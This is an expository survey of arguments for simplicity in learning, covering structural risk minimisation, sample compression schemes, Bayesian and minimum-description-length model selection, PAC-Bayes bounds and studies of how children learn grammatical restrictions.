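Sterkenburg uses these theorems to defend Occam's razor without assuming that the world is simple. Both arguments are about means and ends. The first, from the 2024 paper, has two premises:

1. To have the guarantees of uniform convergence, one must keep the hypothesis class simple.
2. One should aim to have those guarantees.

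The conclusion is that one should aim to keep the class simple. The fundamental theorem supports the first premise. The second premise is weaker, as Sterkenburg accepts, because applying it fully would mean choosing a class with only one hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. How simple the class should be depends on how much data the learner has and which classes are likely to contain a good rule. The guarantees also hold for every possible source, so they can be far too pessimistic for the sources people actually meet. Finally, their probabilities apply before the sample is drawn, so a conclusion about the particular rule the learner ends up with requires a further step.

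The second argument covers classes that are too complex for the first:

1. To have the guarantees of structural risk minimisation for a complex class, one must trade fit for simplicity.
2. One should aim to have those guarantees.

Sterkenburg proves part of the first premise by showing that empirical risk minimisation doesn't achieve nonuniform learnability for any class with infinite VC dimension. The proof uses 2m cases that the class shatters, and a source that labels each one as some reference hypothesis would two thirds of the time and the opposite way one third of the time. In a large sample of m draws, about 60% of the draws are cases that appear only once, and about a third of those have the wrong label. A learner that minimises training error copies these wrong labels. However large m is, the learner's true risk is at least 1/48 above that of the reference hypothesis with a probability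 of more than 1/45.

This doesn't prove that every successful method has to trade fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg acknowledges this and mentions cross-validation, which tests candidate rules on data held back from training, as a possible exception.

The second premise raises a harder problem, because the guarantees are only as good as the learner's ordering of the classes. Sterkenburg's answer is that the learner has much to gain and little to lose. In the example with 100 classes, we can compare the error term for structural risk minimisation with the one for a learner that searches the largest class directly:

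| VC dimension of the class containing the best hypothesis | Error term, as a share of the error term for searching the largest class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

The error term is smaller if the best hypothesis is in any of the first 95 classes, and at worst it is 2% larger. (A smaller example in the same paper compares straight and quadratic boundaries. It gives half-planes a VC dimension of 4 instead of 3, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

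That helps an unlucky learner little if the guarantee for the largest class was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg adds that such a learner will probably find out that it was unlucky. The training error is a reliable guide to the true risk when the learner selects a rule from an early class. If it selects one from a late class despite the large penalty, the ordering was probably a poor match for the problem, and the learner knows to look for a better sequence of classes.

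This is a good reason to fix an ordering of the classes in advance and penalise the later ones, but it doesn't favour any particular ordering. A learner could put strange rules first and get the same kind of guarantee. Critics conclude that any such defence of simplicity is circular.

No choice of weights can give a high-capacity class the strong guarantee available to a low-capacity one. The learner could choose weights that cancel out the differences in capacity between the 100 classes, but because the weights can add up to no more than 1, every class would then have a penalty at least as large as the 100th class has on its own.

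### Keeping a few examples

Although there are infinitely many rectangles, four examples are enough to specify one that fits the sample. Suppose the true papaya rule is a rectangle, and the learner keeps only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest tasty papayas on the chart. The smallest rectangle containing these four includes every tasty papaya in the sample. It also lies inside the true rectangle, so it never accepts a bad papaya. Someone who receives only these four examples can therefore recover all the labels in the sample. The new rule can still under-generalise by rejecting tasty papayas outside the sample.

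Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the general idea of a sample compression scheme in 1986. A compressor takes a sample that some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly, keeps at most k of its labelled examples, and may add up to b bits of side information. A reconstructor then uses only these to produce a rule that is correct on the whole sample. The limits k and b do not depend on the sample's size.

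Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any class with such a scheme is learnable. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, the kept examples and side information determine the rule, so the remaining examples are a fresh test of it. The proof then uses the counting argument for short rules, with one candidate rule for each possible choice of kept examples and side information. There are about 42 billion ways to choose up to four papayas from 1,000, so with 95% confidence the reconstructed rectangle has an error of at most 2.8%. Specifying the choice takes about 35 bits, and the Occam bound gives the same limit for a 35-bit rule that fits the other 996 papayas.

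Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that an ordinary description is a compression scheme that keeps no examples and sends everything as side information. A fixed number of bits can specify only finitely many rules, but a fixed number of examples can specify infinitely many, because the examples can contain real numbers.

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every class with a finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, constructed schemes of size d for maximum classes and asked whether a size proportional to d is enough for every class. Other researchers found general schemes that kept about d log m of the m examples in a sample, so their size still grew with the sample. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir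 Yehudayoff removed the dependence on m with schemes of size 2^O(d).

In November 2026 Cai and colleagues reduced the number of examples to O(d² log² d), plus O(d log² d) bits of side information. An AI system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof for about $344 without any hints about the approach. Its first scheme had size roughly d^16, which it then reduced in several steps.

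The scheme reconstructs the labels by a weighted vote among hypotheses from the class:

1. The compressor and reconstructor agree in advance on an order for all the hypotheses.
2. The compressor keeps a set of examples and ignores their labels. For each labelling of this set that the class can produce, the first hypothesis in the order that gives that labelling becomes a voter. The reconstructor can work out the same list of voters.
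3. To set the weights, the compressor repeatedly finds the example in the whole sample on which the current voters do worst, and reduces the weight of those that got it wrong. It keeps these examples with their labels, so the reconstructor can repeat the process.

The difficult part is choosing the set in step 2 so that some weighting of the voters does well on every example. The proof adds examples in rounds, dividing the hypotheses into smaller and smaller groups. Each round that doesn't produce a suitable set increases the entropy of the division, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread across the groups, by at least a fixed amount. The VC dimension d limits the number of groups, and the entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that number, so the process ends after O(d log d) rounds.

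The theorem describes how the number of kept examples grows with d, but the constants in the proof are so large that its limit for d = 3 is more than 43 billion examples. The proof also doesn't provide a fast way to find the examples or reconstruct the rule.

According to Chernikov's *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026), the conjecture that a size proportional to d is always enough was still open in late November 2026. Chernikov proved that every class has a scheme of size 2^O(d) whose reconstructed rule belongs to the original class, which a weighted vote usually doesn't. Without side information, a scheme for any class of VC dimension d needs at least d/5 examples. Nobody has found a class that needs more than d labelled examples.

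For yes-or-no labels, a class is learnable exactly when it has a sample compression scheme of bounded size. This equivalence fails when there are infinitely many possible labels. Cai and colleagues cite a learnable class, constructed by Chirag Pabbaraju, for which every compression scheme must keep an amount of information that grows with the sample size m at a rate close to log m.

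## The Bayesian account: priors and the size of hypotheses

Statistical learning theory treats all the hypotheses in a class alike until they make errors on the sample. A Bayesian learner instead multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, and then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

posterior weight of h = prior of h × P(data | h) / (sum of prior × P(data | h′) over all hypotheses h′).

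Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. Hypotheses that are too broad assign a lower probability to the data, and a suitable prior gives a low probability to arbitrary narrow ones.

### The size principle

Suppose a hypothesis accepts N cases, and each example is an independent random draw from those cases. One example then has probability 1/N, and n examples have probability (1/N)^n, or zero if the hypothesis rejects any of them. So when two hypotheses accept all the examples, each example favours the smaller one by a factor equal to the ratio of their sizes, a result called the size principle.

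In the language with eight names and eight verbs, "anything goes" accepts four times as many strings as the name-verb rule, so each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 4. After 20 sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of 4^20, or 2^40. If a hypothesis with an L-bit description has a prior weight of 2^(−L), the rule's prior weight was 2^16 times smaller than that of "anything goes". The odds in favour of the rule are now 2^24 to one, or about 17 million to one.

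| Hypothesis | Strings accepted | Prior weight | Probability of the 20 sentences | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 256 | 1 | 2^(−160) | 2^(−160) |
| A name, then a verb | 64 | 2^(−16) | 2^(−120) | 2^(−136) |
| The list of 17 heard sentences | 17 | 2^(−136) | 2^(−82) | 2^(−218) |

(The prior weights should be scaled down to add up to 1, but that doesn't change the ratios.)

The exponents in the last column are the description lengths of 160, 136 and 218 bits from the earlier comparison. The two match for any data because log2(1/(prior × probability of the data)) is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded using it. The hypothesis with the highest posterior weight therefore has the shortest two-part code, and a difference of 24 bits corresponds to odds of 2^24 to 1.

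The list shows why the size principle needs a prior. With equal priors, the list would be about 330 billion times as probable as the rule, and the learner would under-generalise. The prior favours the rule by a factor of 2^120, far more than the 20 sentences favour the list. Many longer lists also contain the 17 sentences, but their priors are so small that together they add only about a third to the weight of the shortest list.

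Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studies the same balance using concepts made up of whole numbers up to 100. Suppose a learner sees 16, 8, 2 and 64, picked at random from an unknown concept. "Powers of two" covers six numbers, from 2 to 64, and "even numbers" covers 50, so these examples are about 4,800 times as probable under the first rule as under the second. But "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" covers only four numbers, so the examples are about five times as probable under it as under "powers of two". The learner will prefer "powers of two" only if its prior is more than five times that of the rule with exceptions.

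Tenenbaum's learner calculates the probability that a new number belongs to the concept by adding the posterior weights of all the hypotheses that include it, rather than by picking one hypothesis. After one example, 16, many hypotheses share the weight, and numbers such as 8 and 17 get intermediate probabilities. After all four examples, "powers of two" has nearly all the weight, and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

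Tenenbaum also tested two simpler learners, and both matched people's judgements less well. One always picked the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples, so when given only the number 16, it accepted no other number. The other averaged over hypotheses but ignored their sizes, so it kept giving weight to broad concepts even after several examples had made them improbable.

### Examples that do not come from the target

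In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee call random sampling from the target "strong sampling". The opposite extreme is "weak sampling", in which someone picks cases without regard to the target and then finds out whether each one belongs to it.

Suppose a child tries out 20 strings because it likes the sound of them, and an adult confirms that all 20 are correct. The choice of strings now carries no information about the language, so the absence of a sentence such as "Anna yawns" wouldn't be evidence that it is incorrect. Both "anything goes" and the name-verb rule predict the adult's answers perfectly, so "anything goes" remains 65,536 times as probable as the rule, however many correct strings the child tries. A single string that the adult called wrong would rule out "anything goes".

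A learner can also assume a mixture of strong and weak sampling. Navarro and colleagues found that most people do this, to varying degrees. If each sentence is equally likely to come from either kind of sampling, the name-verb rule gains a factor of 2.5 per sentence instead of 4, and overtakes "anything goes" at the 13th sentence instead of the ninth.

A wrong assumption about sampling can make a learner generalise too much or too little. If it assumes weak sampling when the examples come from the target, it will keep broad hypotheses for too long. If it assumes strong sampling when a speaker happens to avoid certain sentences, it will conclude that those sentences are ungrammatical.

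### Why flexible models lose probability

So far each hypothesis has been a single rule. A statistical model such as "a coin with an unknown bias" is a family of distributions, with one for each value of its parameters. To compare models, a Bayesian uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the data over the prior for the parameters w:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | w) P(w) dw.

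*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the data from a model whose parameters are drawn at random from the prior.

Two models could describe 20 tosses of a coin. In the first, the coin is fair, and in the second, its probability of heads is unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under the second model, each of the 21 possible numbers of heads has the same probability, 1/21.

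| Heads in 20 tosses | Probability if the coin is fair | Probability with unknown bias | Probability with the best-fitting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6% | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| 13 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 18.4% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| 18 | 0.02% | 4.8% | 28.5% |

The best-fitting bias always fits the data at least as well as the fair coin, so a learner that compared only the best fits would never have a reason to prefer the fair coin. The marginal likelihood favours the fair coin by 3.7 to 1 after 10 heads, and the unknown bias by 3.2 to 1 after 15. The unknown-bias model loses after 10 heads, even without an added penalty for its extra parameter, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and it spreads those probabilities over many outcomes that did not occur.

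The size of this loss is called the Occam factor. It is roughly the width of the range of plausible parameter values after seeing the data, divided by the width before. After 10 heads the factor is 4.8/17.6, or 0.27, because the plausible biases now cover about 27% of the original range.

In a more extreme example, Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with a 100-term polynomial, using the same bell-shaped prior for every coefficient. Both models can fit data that lie on a line, but a polynomial with coefficients drawn from that prior would almost never produce such data, so its marginal likelihood is far lower. The penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads the model's predictions, so a model with many parameters can still have a high marginal likelihood if most of its prior weight is on functions that resemble the data.

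### The Bayesian mixture code

Every distribution has a matching code, so a sender can encode data in log2(1/P(data | model)) bits without stating any parameters. This Bayesian mixture code is never longer than a two-part code with the same prior, because P(data | model) is the sum of prior × probability over all the parameter values, and the two-part code uses only the largest term in that sum.

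For example, suppose a coin's bias is one of nine values, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, all equally likely. A two-part code needs log2 9, or 3.2 bits, to state the bias. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, the mixture code needs only 1.7 bits more than the code for the best-fitting bias.

Averaging over parameters also leads to the penalty of (k/2) log2 n bits that Rissanen obtained by rounding them. As the number of observations n grows, the plausible range for each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the prior stays the same. With k parameters, the Occam factor is therefore proportional to n^(−k/2), which adds (k/2) log2 n bits to the code length. More exactly, for a well-behaved model with best-fitting parameters ŵ, the mixture code exceeds the code for ŵ by about

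(k/2) log2(n/2π) + ½ log2 |I(ŵ)| + log2(1/P(ŵ)) bits.

Here P(ŵ) is the prior density at ŵ, and |I(ŵ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish ŵ from nearby values. The last two terms do not keep growing with n. For 10 heads in 20 tosses, the formula gives 1.8 bits, and the exact figure is 1.9.

### Doing without a prior

A code's regret is the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best-fitting distribution in the model. No code can have zero regret for all data, because if we take each possible data set's probability under its own best-fitting parameters, these probabilities add up to more than 1. For 20 coin tosses, they add up to 6.29 over the 21 possible numbers of heads. Dividing each by 6.29 gives a probability distribution called normalised maximum likelihood (NML).

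The NML code has the same regret, log2 6.29 or about 2.7 bits, for every sequence of 20 tosses. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that this gives it the smallest worst-case regret of any code. Any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, so its regret for that sequence is higher.

| Code for 20 tosses | Regret after 10 heads | After 15 heads | After 20 heads |
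|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with all biases equally likely | 1.9 bits | 2.1 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Mixture with Jeffreys' prior | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits | 3.0 bits |
| NML | 2.7 bits | 2.7 bits | 2.7 bits |

Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1. As the number of tosses grows, the lengths of its mixture code and the NML code become practically identical, except when nearly all the tosses land the same way.

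The total of 6.29 is roughly the number of biases that 20 tosses can tell apart. The logarithm of this total measures a model's complexity better than the number of parameters does. The tutorial compares two formulas for how bright a light of intensity x appears, Stevens's ax^b and Fechner's a ln(x + b), each with two parameters. When researchers generated samples of four measurements from Fechner's formula, Stevens's formula fitted them better in 67% of the trials. Stevens's formula can fit more patterns, so NML penalises it more.

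For many common models, however, the total is infinite. If the unknown parameter is the average of some measurements and could be any number, the model can closely fit a tight cluster of data anywhere on the number line, so the total has no limit. Restricting the average to a range would avoid this, but the boundaries would be arbitrary. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, instead use a "luckiness function", which gives some parameter values more weight than others. Unlike the weights in a prior, these don't have to add up to 1. Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, acknowledges that this brings back some subjectivity, but notes that its effect on the code length is known for every possible data set. NML is therefore an alternative to choosing a prior only for some models.

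### Whether MDL is Bayes in other words

Grünwald calls the claim that "MDL is just Bayes" a myth. One reason for separating them is philosophical. Rissanen objected to assuming that data come from any distribution, since conclusions based on a false assumption may be irrelevant. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, he regarded models as languages for describing properties of the data. On this view, giving the name-verb rule a 16-bit codeword doesn't express a degree of belief that the rule is true.

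In the tutorial's example, the curve is exponential, so no polynomial matches it exactly. MDL still chooses a polynomial whose degree suits the amount of data, as a strategy for predicting well. A Bayesian who interprets the prior literally would have to assign probabilities to polynomials being true while knowing that none is.

Grünwald and Roos also give a mathematical reason. The argument that marginal likelihood prevents overfitting relies only on probabilities adding up to 1. It works for any distribution chosen in advance to represent a model, even one that isn't an average over a prior.

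Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) differs from a Bayesian mixture because the probability it gives to early data can depend on how much data the sender plans to encode. If the sender plans to encode two coin tosses, the NML probability of two heads is 0.400. If the sender plans to encode three, the probability that the first two are heads is 0.397. A Bayesian mixture gives the first two tosses the same probability whether or not a third is planned, so no single prior can reproduce both NML codes.

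Bayesians reply that anyone who fixes a code also fixes a prior, whatever they believe about it. Grünwald and Roos accept that standard Bayesian model comparison is formally one version of MDL, and note that their luckiness estimator is the usual Bayesian one whenever the luckiness function is a probability density. A Bayesian could add that a prior can express how useful a hypothesis is likely to be, and that NML's dependence on the planned number of tosses is a defect.

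This reply holds for two-part and mixture codes, where the numbers and the choices are identical, but not for NML and other codes that are not averages over a prior, even though their lengths are often close to Bayesian ones. Rissanen's philosophy doesn't make the shared calculations more reliable, since Grünwald and Roos report that both methods can perform poorly when every available model is wrong.

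Averaging over hypotheses can give different predictions from selecting one, but both MDL and Bayesian methods can do either. MDL's mixture codes average, and Bayesians sometimes select the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Suppose a child has heard 20 sentences containing every word except "yawns". If "yawns" is a verb, the language has 8 × 8 = 64 sentences. If it is a name, there are 9 × 7 = 63. Both sortings take 16 bits to state, so they have equal priors, and the size principle slightly favours the wrong one, that "yawns" is a name, with a posterior probability of 58%. A learner that selects will therefore reject all eight correct sentences that end with "yawns", while a learner that averages will give each of them a 42% chance of being correct, which better reflects its uncertainty.

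### PAC-Bayes bounds

A posterior can be misleading if the prior was badly chosen. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use a prior but hold whether or not it was a good one. The learner fixes a prior P, sees m independent labelled examples, and then chooses any new set of weights Q for the hypotheses. To label a new case, it draws a hypothesis at random according to Q. In a version by Andreas Maurer, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

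average true risk ≤ average training error + √((D(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

Both averages are weighted by Q. The divergence D(Q‖P) is the average of log2(Q(h)/P(h)) for hypotheses h drawn from Q. It is zero if the learner keeps its prior weights, and it grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses that had little prior weight.

If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis with a prior of 2^(−L), the divergence is L bits, and the formula is nearly the same as the Occam bound for imperfect fits. For the 16-bit rule with 200 labelled strings and 95% confidence, the second term is 21 percentage points, compared with 19 in the Occam bound.

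Spreading the weight over several hypotheses can improve the guarantee by lowering the divergence. Suppose there are 1,024 possible softness cutoffs for tasty papayas, all with equal priors, and 64 of them fit the whole sample. A learner that picks one has a divergence of log2 1,024, or 10 bits. If it spreads its weight evenly over the 64, the divergence is log2(1,024/64), or 4 bits. If the cutoff could be any real number, each cutoff would have a prior probability of zero, so picking one would give an infinite divergence, but spreading the weight over a range of cutoffs would still give a finite one. This is why researchers can apply such bounds to neural networks with real-valued weights.

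Yang and colleagues explain that, by the bits-back argument, the divergence is also a code length. Suppose a sender and receiver both have the papayas, and the sender wants to transmit the labels.

1. The sender picks one of the 64 suitable cutoffs and sends it in 10 bits. Any of them will do, so the sender can use the choice to convey 6 bits of some unrelated message.
2. The receiver uses the cutoff to work out all the labels, and from the labels works out which 64 cutoffs the sender could have picked.
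3. The sender's choice among the 64 then gives the receiver the 6 bits of the other message. The labels have cost only 4 bits.

The marginal likelihood gives the same number. A cutoff drawn from the prior produces the observed labels with probability 64/1,024, or 1/16, so the mixture code for the labels takes 4 bits. In general, the length of the mixture code is the minimum over Q of the average number of bits needed for the data plus D(Q‖P). The Bayesian posterior achieves this minimum.

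Lotfi and colleagues warn that this connection doesn't make the marginal likelihood a reliable way to choose between models. The divergence term penalises a model whose weights had to move far from the prior, even if its predictions are excellent. So the model with the higher PAC-Bayes bound may still have the lower error.

### When the marginal likelihood favours the worse predictor

Suppose a coin lands heads 65% of the time. One model fixes the probability of heads at 60%, and a second, uniform model treats it as unknown, with all values equally likely. After 65 heads in 100 tosses, the marginal likelihood favours the 60% model by about 5 to 1. But the uniform model now predicts heads with a probability of 64.7%, very close to the true 65%. Encoding each future toss would take an average of about 0.0076 bits more than necessary with the 60% model, but only about 0.00003 more with the uniform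 model.

This happens because the marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities a model assigns to each toss, given the tosses before it. The unknown-bias model predicted badly at first, when it had few tosses to learn from, and its score still includes those predictions. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood therefore measures how well the prior predicted the data, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. They also found that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data when comparing neural network designs.

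As a partial remedy, they propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions for the first part of the data. If 32 of the first 50 tosses were heads, the 60% model's whole lead comes from those tosses, and the two models do equally well over the last 50.

The marginal likelihood can be defended as the right tool for a different task, comparing fixed hypotheses, and Lotfi and colleagues agree. For example, early in the twentieth century, astronomers considered several explanations for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, including an undiscovered planet. General relativity fits the observed orbit and could not have explained other possible orbits, so it has a much higher marginal likelihood than the alternatives. With enough data, the marginal likelihood will also usually favour the better predictor. In the coin example, the unknown-bias model's early losses grow only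 with log n, while the 60% model's losses grow in proportion to n. The unknown-bias model would typically take the lead after about 450 tosses.

Grünwald and Roos describe another solution, the "switch distribution", which van Erven and colleagues proposed in 2007. It lets a sender start with a simple model's predictions and switch to a more complex model's once the complex model has learned its parameters. Allowing for a switch at an unknown time takes only a few extra bits. According to Grünwald and Roos, this combines most of the advantages of the standard criteria BIC, which uses the (k/2) log n penalty and is good at identifying a true model, and AIC, which uses a fixed penalty per parameter and is often better for prediction.

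## How people generalise

Many children who have been saying "went" correctly start to say "goed" as well. In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus and colleagues looked for such errors in 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. The errors began after a long period of correct use and continued from the age of two into the school years, at a median rate of 2.5%.

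A low average rate of overregularisation can hide much higher rates for particular verbs and periods. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, analysed 330 hours of recordings of one boy, Brian, between the ages of two and four. The recordings captured 8–10% of what he said and heard. His overall rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one set of recordings shortly before his third birthday. The rate averaged 23% for verbs he used fewer than ten times in the recordings and 2% for those he used at least 100 times.

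In the recordings, Brian used "went" correctly 21 times and his mother used it 1,040 times before he first said "goed", so he had probably heard the word more than 10,000 times by then. He kept saying "goed" for about two months. His errors with "come" lasted almost a year.

A learner that minimised description length would have ruled out "goed" much earlier. Suppose Brian's grammar allowed both forms and gave "goed" a probability of 10%. Forbidding "goed" would save log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, every time he heard "went". Even if the restriction took 90 bits to state, the savings would exceed that after about 600 hearings.

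Marcus and colleagues attribute the errors to lapses of memory. On their account, a child knows both the word "went" and the rule "add -ed". Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but when memory fails, the child applies the rule and says "goed". The child's grammar is correct all along, so there is no over-general rule to unlearn. Adults do the same with rare verbs. In *Why do children say "breaked"?*, Marcus gives the example of "strived", which many adults would say because they seldom hear "strove".

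This account fits the finding that children make fewer errors with verbs their parents use often. But Maslen and colleagues doubt that a weak memory could explain errors that persist through thousands of correct examples. They also note that 10 of Brian's 11 errors with "drive" were "droved". He must have remembered "drove" to say this, yet this memory did not block the rule. *Errors of multiple exponence in child English* (2024) attributes the differing rates of children's past-tense errors to two kinds of mistake and how they interact.

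### Turning bits into years

Other over-generalisations have no irregular word like "went" to correct them. English speakers say both "I gave some money to the museum" and "I gave the museum some money". They say "I donated some money to the museum", but not "I donated the museum some money". Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, estimated how long a learner would need to discover such restrictions by minimising description length. For "donate", the calculation goes as follows:

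1. Write one grammar that treats "donate" like "give", and a second that allows "donate" only in the pattern with "to".
2. Count the extra bits in the second grammar. There are about 90 if the child's whole grammar contains 100,000 symbols, and half as many if it contains 200.
3. Use a large collection of texts to estimate the savings. People usually use "give" without "to", so the first grammar gives the pattern with "to" a probability of only 20%. The second grammar therefore saves log2(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, each time "donate" occurs. It also predicts "give" more accurately, which brings the total saving to 2.6 bits.
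4. Divide the 90 bits by 2.6. The restriction pays off after about 34 uses of "donate". In the British National Corpus, "donate" is common enough that a child who hears six million words a year would meet it about 16 times a year, so learning the restriction would take 2.2 years.

Hsu and Chater did this for 19 constructions and several collections of texts. These are some of their estimates from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which then contained 385 million words:

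| Sentence that the restriction rules out | Bits saved per occurrence | Occurrences per year | Occurrences needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy is shorter than she's" | 1.1 | 1,723 | 185 | 0.1 |
| "I donated the library a book" | 3.4 | 15 | 26 | 1.7 |
| "I fell the ball" | 0.3 | 144 | 283 | 2.0 |
| "I created her a sculpture" | 0.3 | 13 | 263 | 20 |
| "I'm gonna the store" | 0.1 | 37 | 2,132 | 58 |
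| "I suggested her the idea" | 6.2 | 0.2 | 14 | 71 |
| "Who do you think that called mom?" | 0.1 | 24 | 2,866 | 118 |
| "Which team do you wanna win?" | 0.03 | 0.3 | 10,185 | 38,442 |

A child could easily learn the first restriction this way, without being born with it. The last one can't be learned this way, because the relevant kind of question is very rare.

Some estimates depend heavily on the choice of texts. In recordings of adults talking to children, "gonna" is so common that the estimate falls from 58 years to seven months. Those recordings would be the best evidence for all the constructions, but they contain only about 340,000 words, too few to estimate the rarer constructions.

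The years are estimates for an ideal learner using these particular grammars. Hsu and Chater cite a study in which most fifth-grade children failed to notice a wrongly inserted "that". Most young adults notice it, so they must have learned the restriction much faster than the estimated 118 years. They may have used other information, such as intonation, or learned a more general rule that more evidence supports.

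The method also can't check whether a restriction is real. The 2010 study estimated that a learner would need only eight months to discover that "strike" must have an object. But people say "lightning struck", and Hsu and Chater later found 1,961 uses of "strike" without an object in the same American corpus. A learner that compared the two grammars would have kept the broader one, because the narrower one can't produce those sentences.

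### Speakers' judgements and the frequency of verbs

In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) tested 15 constructions on 200 native speakers, after dropping "strike" and three other doubtful verbs. They reasoned that if people learn restrictions from statistics, the restrictions that are easier to learn should leave a stronger sense that the forbidden sentence is wrong.

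Participants rated sentences from 1, "completely fine", to 5, "extremely odd". For "donate", the researchers measured how much odder "Tom donated the hospital a large amount of money" sounded than the version with "to". They subtracted the same difference for "gave", in case people generally prefer one pattern. Each construction appeared in two sets of sentences. The estimated ease of learning correlated with the strength of the judgements at 0.67 in one set and 0.63 in the other.

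The main rival explanation was entrenchment, the idea that a verb heard often in its correct pattern comes to sound wrong in others. It predicts that the strength of the judgements depends on the construction's frequency. The correlations with frequency were 0.43 and 0.38, but neither was statistically significant.

The two explanations often make the same predictions, because frequent constructions also save bits faster. Their predictions differ most for "suggest", "donate" and "that". "Suggest" is rare in the relevant pattern, but the similar verb "tell" nearly always appears without "to", so each occurrence of "suggested the idea to her" is surprising and saves many bits. "That" is more common, but its restriction is complicated to state and each occurrence saves little. The judgements for "suggest" and "that" fitted the description-length explanation better.

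This evidence is suggestive at best. With only 15 constructions, a significant correlation for one measure but not the other doesn't establish that the first predicts better. The prediction also needed an extra assumption, because in the simplest version of MDL a learner either adopts a restriction or doesn't, which doesn't explain why some wrong sentences sound worse than others.

Earlier studies of children point the same way. In one, eight-year-olds were less likely to accept wrong uses of verbs that Hsu and Chater's method rated as easy to learn, except for "pour". Frequency predicted their answers less well, with "fall" as a further exception.

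Another rival is pre-emption, in which hearing one way of expressing a meaning counts as evidence against the others. "I donated some money to the museum" pre-empts "I donated the museum some money", because the speaker could have used either. "I dropped the ball" pre-empts "I fell the ball", but "The ball fell" doesn't, because it leaves out who made the ball fall. Entrenchment and Hsu and Chater's calculation both count "The ball fell" as evidence against "I fell the ball".

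In an experiment published in 1999, Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello taught children made-up verbs in one kind of sentence and tried to get them to use the verbs in another. Some of the children also heard a different way to express what the second kind of sentence would mean. These children over-generalised less, but only if they were about four and a half or older. This supports pre-emption (avoiding a new form because a familiar one already expresses the meaning) as one influence on older children, but doesn't rule out others.

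### What a missing sentence means

How much learners infer from the absence of a sentence may depend on the rest of the language. In 2008 Elizabeth Wonnacott and colleagues taught adults artificial languages with two sentence patterns. Every verb appeared in both patterns in one language, but in only one pattern in another. The learners then heard a new verb in only one pattern. Those who had learned the first language tended to use it in both patterns, while those who had learned the second kept it in the pattern they had heard.

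A learner that considered only sentences containing the new verb would have treated it the same way in both languages. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010) showed that a Bayesian model can reproduce the adults' behaviour by learning about individual verbs and about verbs in general at the same time. If most verbs in a language keep to one pattern, a few sentences are enough to conclude that a new one does too. Hsu and Chater's estimates, which treat each verb separately, may therefore be too long for verbs that belong to a larger group.

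Word learning tests the size principle more directly. Under this principle, each example that fits two hypotheses favours the smaller one. In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed adults and young children one or three examples of a new word and asked them to pick out others. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", participants often included other kinds of dog. After seeing three Dalmatians, they mostly chose only Dalmatians.

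Both meanings fit one Dalmatian or three. But if a tenth of dogs were Dalmatians, one example would favour the narrower meaning by a factor of 10, and three by a factor of 1,000. This reasoning applies only if the examples are drawn from the things the word refers to. In a separate study that year, Xu and Tenenbaum taught words for made-up kinds of object and let some learners choose the second and third examples themselves. Those learners were less likely to settle on the narrow meaning, as the theory predicts.

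A 2011 study found that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank followed up in 2018 with 12 experiments and 600 participants. They found the effect whether people saw the examples together or in sequence, but it depended on the order of the trials. People's expectations about the experiment evidently influence their answers, so it is harder to treat those answers as a pure measure of the size principle.

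### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The linguist Charles Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle to predict when children will apply a rule to new words. According to the principle, they will do so only if the rule has at most N/ln N exceptions among the N words it covers, which is 21 exceptions for 100 words. *Testing Tolerance Principle on Corpus Data* examines when children extend rules such as the English past tense.

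The formula comes from the time it takes to find a word's form in memory. If the learner checks a list of e exceptions before applying the rule, a regular word takes about e checks. Without a rule, the learner would search a list of all N words, starting with the most common. In natural language, the second most common word is typically about half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, so the average search would take about N/ln N checks. The rule saves time only if e is smaller than N/ln N.

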